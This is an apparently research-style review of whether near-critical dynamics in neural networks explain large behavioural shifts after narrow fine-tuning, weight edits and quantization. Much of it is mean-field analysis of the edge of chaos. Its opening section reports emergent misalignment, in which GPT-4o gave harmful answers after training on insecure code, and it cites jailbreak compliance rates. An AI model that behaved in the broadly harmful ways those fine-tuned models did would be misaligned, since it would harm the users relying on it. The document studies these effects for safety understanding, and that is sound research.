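# Does Training Near Criticality Let Small Fine-Tunes Cause Large Behavioural Shifts?

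## What is the hypothesis, and what does "near criticality" mean?

Small changes to a trained language model sometimes alter its behaviour far more than intended. One possible explanation, drawn from the physics of phase transitions, is that successful neural networks operate near a critical point, a boundary between two phases of a system, where small causes can have very large effects.

Three cases show the kind of change at issue. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag,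 2026) set one of Mistral-7B's approximately seven billion weights to zero. The model's score on a four-choice science test fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, roughly the score expected from guessing. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) rounded the weights of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to 4 bits. The original complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get round a model's refusals), and the rounded copy complied with 34.8%.

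A language model is a calculation that turns a text into a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. Most are multipliers arranged in matrices, which the model applies layer by layer. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error on example texts. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.

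Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by freezing each original matrix and adding to it the product BA of two thin matrices, which are the only ones trained. In OLMo-1B, which Subramanian and colleagues also studied, a 2,048 by 2,048 attention matrix has about 4.2 million entries, while a pair of thin matrices of rank 8 has 32,768. Across the whole model, the number of parameters LoRA trained was 0.16% of the number in the model, yet BA can change every entry of the matrices it is added to.

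Quantization stores weights at lower numerical precision. At 4 bits each weight takes one of sixteen values, which shrinks the model to about a quarter of its size and changes nearly every weight slightly.

Betley and colleagues use "emergent misalignment" for the broadly harmful or deceptive behaviour they found after fine-tuning models on a narrow dataset. They follow other language-model researchers in using "emergent" for unexpected behaviours found only in sufficiently large or capable models, and the word does not imply a phase transition.

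The three changes are small in different ways. The fine-tune had a narrow subject, the Mistral-7B edit changed a single number, and the 4-bit copy differs slightly almost everywhere. But an edit with a narrow aim can still change the weights a lot. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) edited one fact in the older OpenAI model GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fifty-fold, but the change to the weights was about a thousand times outside the range of harmless edits. Showing that a model is unusually sensitive therefore requires comparing the effect with the measured size of the change that caused it, and physics has a standard way of doing that.

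### Phase transitions and critical points

Each atom in a piece of iron acts as a tiny magnet and tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat disrupts this alignment. Below about 770 °C, enough alignment remains that the iron can stay magnetised without an external magnetic field. Above that temperature, the atoms point in random directions and the magnetisation disappears. This change between phases is called a phase transition. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity an experimenter varies. Magnetisation is the order parameter, a measurable quantity that distinguishes the phases.

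Susceptibility is how much a measured quantity changes per unit of a small change in a control parameter. For a magnet the usual choice is the magnetisation that a weak outside field produces, with the field as a second control parameter. The correlation length, written ξ, is the distance over which the atoms' fluctuations remain related. Near the critical temperature T_c it grows as

ξ ∼ |T − T_c|^(−ν),

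where the exponent ν, as Stephenson and Macomber (2026), in *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines*, explain, depends on the dimension and symmetry of the system and not on its microscopic details. In the two-dimensional Ising model, a standard simplified magnet, T_c is 2.269 in the model's natural units and ν is 1. Halving the distance to T_c doubles the correlation length. It also multiplies the susceptibility, whose exponent is 7/4, by about 3.4. At T_c itself both quantities diverge, though only in an infinitely large system. A finite one shows a tall peak.

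A magnet near its critical point is this sensitive only to fields that line up with its order parameter. A uniform field pushes every atom the same way and produces the diverging response. A field of equal strength that alternates in direction from each atom to the next does not, because its pushes cancel out.

Not every sudden change is critical. Water freezes abruptly, without a diverging response beforehand, and very pure water can stay liquid below 0 °C, so the temperature at which it changes phase depends on whether it is being cooled or warmed. Physicists call this hysteresis. Criticality occurs at continuous transitions. *Unveiling the intrinsic dynamics of biological and artificial neural networks* (2023) defines it as arising when one phase loses its stability and "shifts continuously to another phase".

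### Three things called critical

Neural network researchers use the vocabulary of criticality to describe signals passing through layers, the steps of an optimiser, and sudden changes of behaviour during fine-tuning.

The edge of chaos concerns signals. Give a network two nearly identical inputs and follow the difference between them from layer to layer. Weak weights shrink the difference, which is the ordered phase, and strong weights enlarge it, which is the chaotic phase. Vock and Meisel (2026), in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, moved networks with nine hidden layers from one phase to the other by multiplying all the starting weights by a common factor. They located the boundary with a finite-depth Lyapunov exponent,

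λ₀ = (1/L) log Λ₀,

where L is the number of layers and Λ₀ is the largest factor by which the network stretches a tiny change in its input. The exponent is zero at the edge. An exponent of 0.1 would stretch a difference about 2.5 times over nine layers and about 22,000 times over a hundred. Theorists often work instead with the layer multiplier χ, the factor by which one layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby signals, which equals 1 at the edge.

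Even within this usage, "critical" and "highly susceptible" are different properties. In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025), every point on the edge of chaos is critical only in the sense that a correlation depth diverges, which means the network preserves the relation between two inputs through an unlimited number of layers. Susceptibility peaks along a narrower ridge, where the variance of the weights is close to 1 and the variance of the biases (constants added at each unit) is close to 0.

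The edge of stability concerns the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Gradient descent with step size η is stable only while the sharpness, the largest curvature of the training loss, stays below 2/η. In the edge-of-stability regime, the sharpness hovers near that limit. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) treats training as a dynamical system and finds hints that, at large step sizes, runs from nearly the same starting point drift apart. It describes a connection with the edge of chaos as only "suggestive".

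The remaining usage refers to sudden changes of behaviour during fine-tuning. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) examines direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One 7-billion-parameter model's performance on logic questions changed abruptly as the method's strength setting, β, varied. The results depended on the random seed and on the path training took to a given β. The paper calls this a phase transition but claims no critical exponents, and describes its physics vocabulary as "an organizing framework, not a thermodynamic assertion". The path dependence resembles freezing water more than a magnet at its critical point. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, explicitly liken the stages of post-training to crystallisation. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) stretches the term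 further, applying it to the collapse of a model's language ability after researchers silence enough of a small set of neurons.

None of these implies the others. The edge of chaos depends on the weights and the inputs, so an untrained network can already be there, and changing the step size doesn't change how signals pass through it. The edge of stability does depend on the step size, and gradient descent can reach it in a network with one hidden layer, which is too shallow for differences to grow or fade with depth.

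A model's answers can change suddenly without the model being at either edge. Suppose that a model scores a safe answer two points above a harmful one, and that fine-tuning steadily lowers this lead until the safe answer trails by one point. If the model always gives the higher-scoring answer, it switches to the harmful answer as soon as that answer's score overtakes the safe one's, although nothing inside the model has changed abruptly. Conversely, because a network has a finite number of layers, its scores can respond in proportion to small changes even on the edge of chaos. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that apparent phase transitions in the LoRA matrices during fine-tuning did not consistently accompany misaligned behaviour.

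### The four premises

The edge of chaos is the usual meaning of the claim that successful networks are near-critical, so an explanation of the opening cases has to start there. It then needs several further steps. Set out as a chain, the hypothesis reads:

1. Trained networks sit near a critical point.
2. Nearness to that point makes their outputs unusually sensitive to small changes in the weights.
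3. This sensitivity reaches behaviour across inputs unrelated to the change.
4. This sensitivity, and not some other mechanism, produced the shifts that researchers have observed after narrow fine-tunes, small edits and quantization.

The step from premise 1 to premise 2 switches from one kind of sensitivity to another. A Lyapunov exponent describes the response to a change in the input, whereas a fine-tune changes the weights. Also, small differences grow steadily from layer to layer on the chaotic side, but at the edge itself a typical small difference stays about the same size.

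Sensitivity to weights also falls short of premise 3. For a small weight change δθ, the output on an input x moves by approximately

δf(x) ≈ J(x) δθ,

where J(x) is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights, that is, the matrix of their first derivatives. Premise 2 says that J(x) is large. A large J(x) on its own would lead one to expect large errors pointing in all directions, but emergent misalignment moves answers to many different questions the same way. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this as an open question in earlier work: why narrow fine-tuning yields coherent, transferable shifts instead of "scattered or task-specific errors".

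A defender of the hypothesis can point to a magnet near its critical point, where a weak uniform field turns distant atoms together because the correlation length is long. The analogy requires an order parameter for the network, perhaps the share of misaligned answers, and a fine-tune that pushes along it. But an explanation that depends so much on the direction of the push is close to its main rival, in which unrelated inputs share directions in weight space, with or without a critical point.

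Premise 4 is a causal claim, and it could be false for a network that satisfied the other three. The Mistral-7B collapse, for example, may well have had a different cause. Subramanian and colleagues took the position of the weight whose zeroing caused the collapse from earlier work, which had traced unusually large activations (the signals inside the network) to individual weights. When they chose weights by size alone, zeroing the two largest in each of five other models, there was no measurable effect. The collapse therefore looks like the result of removing one indispensable part, and it gives little reason to think that the whole network was delicate.

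### What the hypothesis predicts

If general sensitivity explains the cases, random weight changes of equal size should also shift behaviour. Researchers can test this with a matched perturbation, a control change of the same size as the real one but with a different pattern or sign. Kaya made such controls from the 4-bit rounding error by shuffling it, replacing it with Gaussian noise, or reversing its sign. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that a random push to a magnet may also largely miss the order parameter. But if only changes in particular directions are expected to shift behaviour, general sensitivity no longer explains the shifts.

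The response should also be disproportionate near a threshold. Exactly at the critical temperature, the magnetisation of the two-dimensional Ising model grows as the fifteenth root of a weak applied field, so half the field still produces about 95% of the effect. A change that carries a system across a transition instead has little effect at first and then a large one. A response proportional to the size of the change would fit neither pattern, and would count against the idea that a fine-tune or a rounding error pushed the model across a boundary. It would not rule out criticality altogether, because a system near its critical point, but not at it, responds steeply but proportionally to a weak enough push.

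Finally, if the hypothesis is right, models nearer criticality should shift more in behaviour. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers nearly absent in weaker models, at about 20% in GPT-4o and at about 50% in the later GPT-4.1. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) ranks eight models by "susceptibility" to emergent misalignment, averaged over thirteen fine-tuning datasets. The values span almost the full range of the measure and show no clear relationship with model size. Susceptibility here means the average size of the behavioural shift rather than the shift per unit of change in a control parameter, so the ranking alone cannot show which models are near a critical point. A proper test would measure each model's distance from criticality separately, for instance with a Lyapunov exponent taken before fine-tuning, and compare it with the shift that follows.

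### Who has come closest to proposing it

*Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025) comes closest to a full defence of premise 1. It examined 80 image classifiers and found that the more accurate ones tended to lie closer to the critical point. *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Feng, 2019) had already argued that training pushes vision models toward that edge as they improve. *PLDR-LLMs Reason At Self-Organized Criticality* (2026) extends the idea to one family of language models, in which a near-critical model wrote meaningful text and a sub-critical one produced seemingly random fragments.

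These works treat criticality as a benefit. Vock and Meisel associate it with sensitivity to inputs, but also report that training networks toward the critical point makes them more robust. They attribute the decline of models trained on successive tasks or on AI-generated data to a loss of criticality. On that view, leaving the critical point harms a network, which is nearly the opposite of what the fragility hypothesis requires.

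Other authors link criticality to sensitivity in general but do not apply the link to fine-tuning. Stephenson and Macomber describe critical phenomena as transitions at which "small perturbations have large effects". Howard, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points*, define criticality as a state in which a system becomes sensitive to scale, correlation structure and perturbation, and develop the idea for whole ensembles of networks. Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues (2025), in *The Universe Learning Itself*, come closest to joining premises 1 and 2. They write that in near-critical brains, small parameter shifts can "dramatically reshape accessible trajectories", and they count neural networks among near-critical systems. Their paper is a narrative that runs from the Big Bang to machine learning, with no new model or experiment.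 Truong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, proposes a speculative framework that covers both prebiotic chemistry and transitions in alignment training, but it concerns reorganisation at a threshold more than sensitivity to small weight changes.

A limited search of preprints found no study that measures distance from criticality and links it to sensitivity to weight changes, and then to a broad change in behaviour. Kaya studies refusal in three small chat models and comes closest to testing the predictions about random changes and disproportionate response, but does not relate the results to the models' distance from a critical point.

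## What does mean-field theory say about small changes to weights?

The second premise concerns how a network responds to changed weights, whereas the edge of chaos concerns how it responds to changed inputs. Theorists can calculate both for networks with random weights using mean-field theory, which assumes layers so wide that a sum over a layer's units behaves like its average. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) used it to locate the transition between order and chaos. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) then calculated how many layers a signal survives on each side of that transition. The same equations give the effect of changing the weights, which depends heavily on whether the changes to different weights are independent or coordinated.

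### How signals travel through a random network

In a fully connected network, every unit receives signals from all N units of the layer before. Unit i of layer l computes

z_i^l = Σ_j W_ij^l φ(z_j^(l−1)) + b_i^l,

where W holds the weights, b the biases, and φ is the activation function, a fixed curve such as tanh or ReLU (which passes positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero). Before training, each weight is a random draw from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, and each bias a draw from one with variance σ_b². Since z_i is a sum of many small independent terms, it also follows a bell curve. A single number describes the size of the signal, the variance q, which changes from layer to layer as

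q^l = σ_w² E[φ(√q^(l−1) ζ)²] + σ_b².

Here ζ is a standard normal variable and E is the average over it. In a tanh network, q settles at a fixed value q*, often within four layers.

The correlation c between the signals from two inputs changes more slowly. Once q has settled, it follows

c^l = (σ_w² E[φ(u_a) φ(u_b)] + σ_b²) / q*,

where u_a and u_b are normal variables with variance q* and correlation c^(l−1). A correlation of 1 is always a fixed point, because identical inputs stay identical. Whether nearly identical inputs stay close depends on the slope of this map at c = 1, which is the layer multiplier:

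χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* ζ)²].

A small difference δ_j at unit j becomes φ′(z_j)δ_j after the activation function. Each unit in the next layer takes a randomly weighted sum of these differences. Together, these two steps multiply the average squared difference by χ.

When χ is below 1, all inputs end up with the same representation. When it is above 1, nearby inputs separate until their correlation reaches some value c* below 1. In the ordered phase the remaining difference between the correlation and 1 falls as e^(−l/ξ), with a depth scale

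ξ = −1 / ln χ.

The depth scale is about 9.5 layers at χ = 0.9 and 99.5 layers at χ = 0.99, and it diverges at χ = 1. In experiments on small images, Schoenholz and colleagues could train networks that were not much deeper than this scale. Backpropagation multiplies the squared gradient by the same χ at each layer, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one.

These results explain why the edge of chaos is a good place to begin training. He initialisation, a standard recipe for ReLU networks, sets σ_w² = 2 with no biases. Fernandez Sarmiento (2026) notes in *Dropout Universality* that this is exactly the critical value. Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2025) found in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* that deep networks need to start at criticality to generalise well, but that starting there isn't enough.

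### Independent noise in every weight

Suppose that someone copies a network and adds a small random number to each weight of the copy, independently of the other weights. Both networks receive the same input. Let D^l be the average squared difference between their signals at layer l. Each layer multiplies the difference it receives by χ, and its own altered weights add a new squared error ε²:

D^l = χ D^(l−1) + ε².

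The two contributions simply add because the noise is independent of everything upstream, so their cross terms average to zero. If the noise is a fraction s of the weights' typical size, ε² is s²σ_w²E[φ²], which equals s²q* in a network without biases. Starting from no difference at the input, L layers give

D^L = ε² (1 + χ + χ² + … + χ^(L−1)) = ε² (χ^L − 1) / (χ − 1),

or simply Lε² at χ = 1.

In a network of 50 layers, the total squared error is about 10ε² at χ = 0.9, 50ε² at χ = 1 and 1,160ε² at χ = 1.1. Noise of 1% in the weights therefore changes the output by about 3%, 7% and 34% of its size, respectively. Sensitivity rises steadily with χ and does not peak at the edge of chaos. In squared error, the critical network is five times as sensitive as the ordered one, and the chaotic network is 23 times as sensitive as the critical one.

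The defender of premise 2 has a reply. With unlimited depth, the sum in the ordered phase is ε²/(1 − χ), which does diverge at the edge. Fernandez Sarmiento analyses this limit for dropout, a training method that switches off random units. Two passes of the same input through the network with different units switched off produce different signals. For smooth activation functions near the edge, their disagreement m = 1 − c settles where

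h = κm² − (χ − 1)m.

Here h is the disagreement that the noise adds in one layer, and κ is a constant that depends on the curvature of the activation function. The same equation covers small independent weight noise, with h equal to about s²/2. It resembles the equation for a magnet, with h as the applied field and m as the magnetisation. In the ordered phase, m is about h/(1 − χ), so it is proportional to h. In the chaotic phase, m is about (χ − 1)/κ, however small the noise is. At the edge between the two phases, m is √(h/κ), so halving the noise in each weight halves the disagreement, whereas in the ordered phase the disagreement would fall to a quarter.

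The divergence is therefore real, but it appears only in networks with enough layers. At the edge, the number of layers before the disagreement settles scales as h^(−1/2) for smooth activations and as h^(−1/3) for ReLU. For 1% weight noise, this is about forty layers for ReLU and over a hundred for a typical tanh network. In shallower networks, the disagreement still adds up roughly layer by layer, as in the simple sum.

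The sum also shows which layers matter most, because the squared error from noise in layer l is multiplied by χ^(L−l) by the time it reaches the output. At the edge (χ = 1) every layer contributes equally, but at χ = 1.1 the first 10 of 50 layers account for about 62% of the squared error. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) added noise to one layer at a time of a trained image classifier, and accuracy fell most for the lower layers. A multiplier above 1 would produce that pattern, although early layers may also matter more for other reasons.

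For larger changes, the effect depends heavily on the activation function. Li and Saad (2019), in *Large Deviation Analysis of Function Sensitivity in Random Deep Neural Networks*, compare a random network with a copy whose weight vectors they rotate slightly, and track the overlap between their signals. By their formula, in a network whose units output only +1 or −1, replacing 1% of each weight's size with noise lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.99 after one layer, 0.76 after three and 0.37 after five. This network is as chaotic as possible because the jump in its activation function makes χ infinite. In a ReLU network at its critical point, the same noise leaves an overlap of about 0.998 after 50 layers.

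Li and Saad also apply their method to two ways of compressing a network. Deleting a random fraction p of the connections and rescaling the rest has the same effect as a rotation with s² = p. Keeping only the sign of each weight, the most extreme form of quantization, has the same effect as deleting about 36% of the connections. Rounding therefore acts like independent noise of the same size in wide random networks. This may not hold for trained networks, because training arranges their weights in patterns that rounding may disturb unevenly.

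### Changing all the weights together

The effects of coordinated weight changes add up in proportion to the number of layers, L, while those of independent changes add up in proportion to √L. Multiplying every weight in a 50-layer network by 1.01 makes a signal small enough to stay in the straight part of the tanh curve grow by an extra 1% at each layer, so it is 64% larger at the output. Independent noise of the same size causes a 7% change at the edge of chaos.

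This is also the case in which a susceptibility diverges for the network's own signal. In a tanh network without biases, tanh² x is about x² − (2/3)x⁴ for small x, which turns the equation for the variance into

q* = σ_w² (q* − 2q*²).

Its solution just above σ_w² = 1 is q* ≈ (σ_w² − 1)/2. At or below that value the signal dies out. The variance q* rises from zero with a finite slope, but the signal strength √q* rises as the square root of σ_w² − 1, and its slope is

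d√q* / dσ_w² ≈ (σ_w² − 1)^(−1/2) / (2√2),

which diverges at the transition. At σ_w² = 1.001, for example, making every weight 0.05% larger raises the settled signal strength by 41%.

*Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* focuses on this response because learning acts mainly by changing connections. Biases act like an external field on a magnet. They keep the signal from dying out even when the weights are weak, which turns the divergence into a finite peak that shrinks as the biases grow.

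Network depth also limits this response. Near the transition, the signal takes about 1/(σ_w² − 1) layers to settle, which is a thousand layers in the example. In a 50-layer network, the same 0.05% increase changes the signal by at most about 2.5%.

Modern architectures remove much of what is left. Layer normalisation, a standard component of language models, divides each signal vector by its own standard deviation. If a layer without biases feeds straight into this step, doubling all its weights has no effect on the output. Some coordinated changes still affect the output. Rescaling the output matrix after the last normalisation multiplies all the model's scores by the same factor, which changes how random its choices are but not their ranking. Enlarging one branch of a network relative to another changes the balance between them. The weights that control attention are a special case, discussed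 below.

Fine-tuning changes weights in whatever directions reduce the loss on its examples, so it doesn't much resemble independent noise or a common rescaling. The important question is then how changes in those directions affect the model's outputs on other inputs.

### How training on one input moves the others

After one small gradient step of size η on an input x′, the output on another input x changes by approximately

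δf(x) ≈ −η Θ(x, x′) e(x′),

where e(x′) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on x′. The factor Θ(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ is the tangent kernel, the inner product of the weight gradients at the two inputs. It is large when the weights that affect one output also affect the other in the same direction. In an infinitely wide network with the standard scaling, the kernel stays constant throughout training, so it determines the outcome of a whole training run and not just of one step.

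Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, calculate the kernel layer by layer:

Θ^(l+1)(x, x′) = K^(l+1)(x, x′) + χ_c Θ^l(x, x′).

The first term, the covariance of the two signals, comes from the newest layer's weights. The second carries forward the contribution of earlier layers. Here χ_c is the layer multiplier for two signals with correlation c. When x and x′ are the same input, χ_c is χ, and the kernel is q*(χ^L − 1)/(χ − 1). This is the same sum as for independent weight noise, because both add up the squared gradient over all the weights.

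For two different inputs the outcome depends on the phase. At large depth L, the limits are:

| Phase | Kernel of an input with itself | Kernel of two different inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered, χ < 1 | q*/(1 − χ) | q*/(1 − χ) | 1 |
| Edge of chaos, χ = 1 | Lq* | Lq*/3 | 1/3 |
| Chaotic, χ > 1 | grows as χ^L | stays finite | 0 |

*Order and Chaos* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2019) proves the first and last ratios and bounds how fast they converge with depth. In the ordered phase, the ratio differs from 1 by at most a constant times Lχ^L. In the chaotic phase, it falls at least exponentially with depth, provided the two inputs are neither identical nor opposite.

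The ratio of one third at the edge follows from the kernel's recursion. Two signals at the edge become more alike slowly, and their disagreement after l layers is about 1/(κl). This lowers their multiplier from 1 to about 1 − 2/l. If the kernel between them grows as al, the recursion gives a = q* − 2a, so a = q*/3. In a ReLU network the multiplier is about 1 − 3/l, so the ratio is one quarter.

There is therefore a trade-off between how strongly a network responds to weight changes and how widely training on one input affects other inputs. Deep in the ordered phase, training on one input changes the outputs for all inputs equally, but the network's overall response to weight changes is weak. The response is strong deep in the chaotic phase, where training on one input barely changes the outputs for others. Premise 3 requires a strong response that also reaches unrelated inputs, and the edge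 of chaos gives an intermediate amount of both.

For a fixed step size, training on one input changes the output for another most, in absolute terms, near the edge, and this peak effect grows with depth. In a 50-layer network, the kernel between two different inputs is about 10q* at χ = 0.9, about 17q* at χ = 1 and, to a first approximation, 10q* or less at χ = 1.1. This is the closest that mean-field theory comes to the hypothesis. But researchers usually fine-tune a model until it fits its examples, rather than for a fixed number of fixed-size steps. The relevant measure is then how much other outputs change for a given change on the examples, and the ratio that determines this is highest in the ordered phase.

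The number of examples also matters. Suppose that a fine-tune moves the output on n examples by the same amount, and that the ratio between any two inputs is r. The formula of Xiao and colleagues for the final prediction then moves the output on an unseen input by a fraction

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

of that amount. At the edge of chaos, where r is 1/3, one example moves the unseen output by a third as much and ten examples by 83%. With 6,000 examples, even a ratio of 0.001 gives 86%. Many examples that push the same way can therefore cause a broad shift with very little overlap between individual inputs. The overlap does not have to come from criticality.

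This calculation also shows the limits of the theory. The kernel of a very deep random network is nearly the same for every pair of different inputs, so the theory predicts nearly the same shift for a question about ethics as for one about cooking. Emergent misalignment is broad but selective, and a model's ability to treat related questions alike has to come from what it has learned.

Xiao and colleagues trained finite-width image classifiers across a grid of depths and weight variances. Deep in the chaotic phase, the networks fitted every training image, but their accuracy on new images was around 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. In the ordered phase, networks generalised better but became harder to train.

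Jacot and colleagues show that layer normalisation after the activation function can push a wide network with small biases into the chaotic phase, while normalisation before it has no effect in the wide-network limit they study. On this account, normalisation can narrow the effect of training on one input while also protecting the network against changes of scale.

### Residual connections, attention and finite width

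The networks analysed so far lack the residual connections of modern language models. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block only adjusts its input. In a ReLU network that starts at the edge of chaos, the tangent kernel grows linearly with depth. Xiao and colleagues find that residual connections make it grow exponentially, and that layer normalisation could help prevent this.

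In a simplified calculation for this combination, each block receives a normalised copy of the running total and adds an independent signal of variance 1. After l blocks the total has variance l + 1, so each new block matters less than the one before. Each block multiplies squared differences in its normalised input by χ, and noise in its weights adds ε², as before. After 50 blocks the squared error, relative to the signal, is about 3.0ε² at χ = 0.9, 3.5ε² at χ = 1 and 4.2ε² at χ = 1.1, compared with 10ε², 50ε² and 1,160ε² in the plain network. The architecture removes nearly all the difference between the phases, so we can infer little about the whole model's sensitivity from a modest departure from χ = 1 in a block.

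Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, also contain attention layers. These let each token (a word or word fragment) gather information from other tokens, with weights that depend on how well its "query" matches their "keys". Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, follow the similarity between tokens in one text, instead of between two inputs. If the starting query and key weights are too small, every token attends equally to all the others and their representations become identical. If they are too large, each token fixes on a few others at random, and training becomes unstable. The two regimes meet at a critical scale

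β_c = √(2 / (q(q − p))),

where q is the average squared size of a token's representation and p the average overlap between two tokens. The scale β is proportional to the variance of the query and key weights.

A very small coordinated change to the weights can have a large effect here. For tokens of unit size with an average similarity of 0.01, the similarity after one attention layer is 1 up to the critical scale, in the limit of infinitely long texts. From there, increasing the query and key weights by just 0.5% each raises β by 1% and cuts the similarity to about 0.5. The drop is steep but continuous, with a finite slope. Normalising the tokens beforehand does not prevent it, because the query and key weights act afterwards.

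This may be the strongest theoretical example of near-critical sensitivity to weights in a transformer, but two features of real models and data limit its relevance. Real texts are finite, which blurs the transition, and residual connections carry the original tokens past the attention layer. Successful training also does not require β to be at the critical value. Giorlandino and Goldt find that a 60-layer BERT-type model can be trained throughout a region with small query and key weights and strong residual connections. Models that started in either of the failing regimes did not train.

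Small differences can also grow during text generation, because a language model feeds each word it produces back into its input. *Dynamical Mean-Field Theory of Self-Attention Neural Networks* (Poc-López and Aguilera, 2024) studies this loop in a single attention layer with random binary weights and a memory of four tokens. Varying the randomness of the output changes the generated sequence from periodic to chaotic. Generation can run for far more steps than a network has layers, so limits from finite depth do not apply. But the paper's model leaves out residual connections, normalisation and training, and chaos in the wording of a text need not change its meaning in any consistent direction.

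Finite width moves the edge of chaos. In a network of width N, the multiplier fluctuates from layer to layer. A product of fluctuating factors usually shrinks even when their average is 1. For example, growth by 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calculates that the typical network therefore becomes critical at a larger weight variance. For tanh with a bias variance of 0.05, the shift is about 8/N. The average over many networks becomes critical at a smaller weight variance, because a few networks with unusually large growth dominate it.

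This matters a lot in narrow networks. By the same formula, a tanh network on the infinite-width edge of chaos shrinks squared differences 14-fold over a hundred layers at a width of 64, but by only about 4% at a width of 4,096, which is typical of a language model. Tamai and colleagues found that the Lyapunov exponents of random tanh networks were already close to the infinite-width prediction at a width of 50.

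The tangent kernel is less reliable at finite width, because it can change during training. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) measured this change in ReLU and tanh networks and found that it was small at any depth in the ordered phase, large and increasing with depth in the chaotic phase, and in between near the edge. Consistent with this, *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) shows mathematically that the change in one training step tends to zero with depth in the ordered phase. The theory's prediction that training on one input hardly changes the outputs for others is therefore least secure, because it applies to the chaotic phase, where the kernel changes most.

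### Which assumptions fail after training

All these calculations assume independent random weights. Training creates correlations between weights, within a layer and across layers, so their variance alone no longer determines χ. A trained network can also stretch some directions strongly while shrinking most others. An average multiplier then describes the network's response to random noise, but not to a change along one of the stretched directions.

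Xiao and colleagues state that their theory does not directly apply to networks that are too narrow, are trained with large steps, or scale their parameters differently. In those cases the tangent kernel can change substantially as the network learns new features. Fine-tuning may keep the weights close to their starting values, which makes a first-order description more plausible, but that description has to use the trained model's kernel rather than a random network's.

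A network that starts at the edge of chaos does not necessarily stay there. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* suggests that trained networks will not generally remain near criticality, because the tasks they learn introduce characteristic scales of their own. Mean-field theory gives good reasons to begin training near the edge, but finding out where training ends requires measurement.

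## Are trained networks actually near the edge of chaos?

After training, the variance of a network's weights no longer gives the layer multiplier χ, so researchers have to measure how the network responds to real inputs. The best evidence comes from image classifiers, which are on the chaotic side of the critical point by the usual measure. There are only a few small studies of language models, and they disagree about where in the network differences grow.

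### How researchers measure criticality after training

The most direct measures use the Jacobian of a layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. Its singular values are the factors by which the layer stretches or shrinks small changes in different directions. In a layer with as many outputs as inputs, the mean of their squares is the average factor by which the layer multiplies the squared size of a small change in a random direction, so it corresponds to χ. The finite-depth Lyapunov exponent λ₀ instead uses Λ₀, the largest singular value of the Jacobian from the network's input to its output.

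χ measures average stretching and λ₀ measures the largest, so the two can put the same network on different sides of the edge. In a wide random network with χ = 1 and signals small enough for the activation function to be nearly linear, a typical small difference keeps its size. Yet nine layers together stretch one direction about fivefold, which gives a λ₀ of 0.18. At that depth, λ₀ would be zero only if χ were about 0.70, well inside the ordered phase. The discrepancy shrinks with depth, and at 100 layers with χ = 1, λ₀ is only 0.03. A slightly positive λ₀ can therefore occur when χ is 1 or even less.

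Vock and Meisel define the branching parameter σ as the average activity of the output layer divided by that of the input layer, and use Σ = |1 − σ| as the distance from criticality. This ratio only measures how the size of signals changes. In a network with normalisation layers, signals can keep their size while the differences between them grow, so σ can be close to 1 in a chaotic network.

### Image classifiers

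In a 2025 study, Vock and Meisel applied these measures to 80 classifiers from TorchVision, a public library of pre-trained models. The classifiers ranged from early convolutional networks to vision transformers, all trained on the same 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Every one had a positive λ₀. Over a decade of models, both λ₀ and Σ fell by more than a factor of ten. The rank correlation with time was −0.46 for λ₀, −0.37 for Σ and 0.72 for accuracy. Across the 80 models, accuracy correlated more strongly with nearness to the critical point than with model size.

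Newer networks differ from older ones in many ways, so Vock and Meisel fitted statistical models that accounted for 21 families of architecture. The criticality measures alone explained 32–50% of the variance in accuracy, while the numbers of parameters and modules explained 7–20%. All four together explained just over 60%, and adding the architecture family raised this above 87%. A good deal of the variation depends on the family in ways that the four measures do not capture.

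The exponent also depends on depth. A network that stretches a small change 1,000-fold in total has a λ₀ of 0.69 if it has 10 layers and 0.069 if it has 100. The deeper network appears ten times closer to criticality, although its output is just as sensitive. Vock and Meisel therefore checked the total stretch, Λ₀, and found that it too was smaller in the more accurate models.

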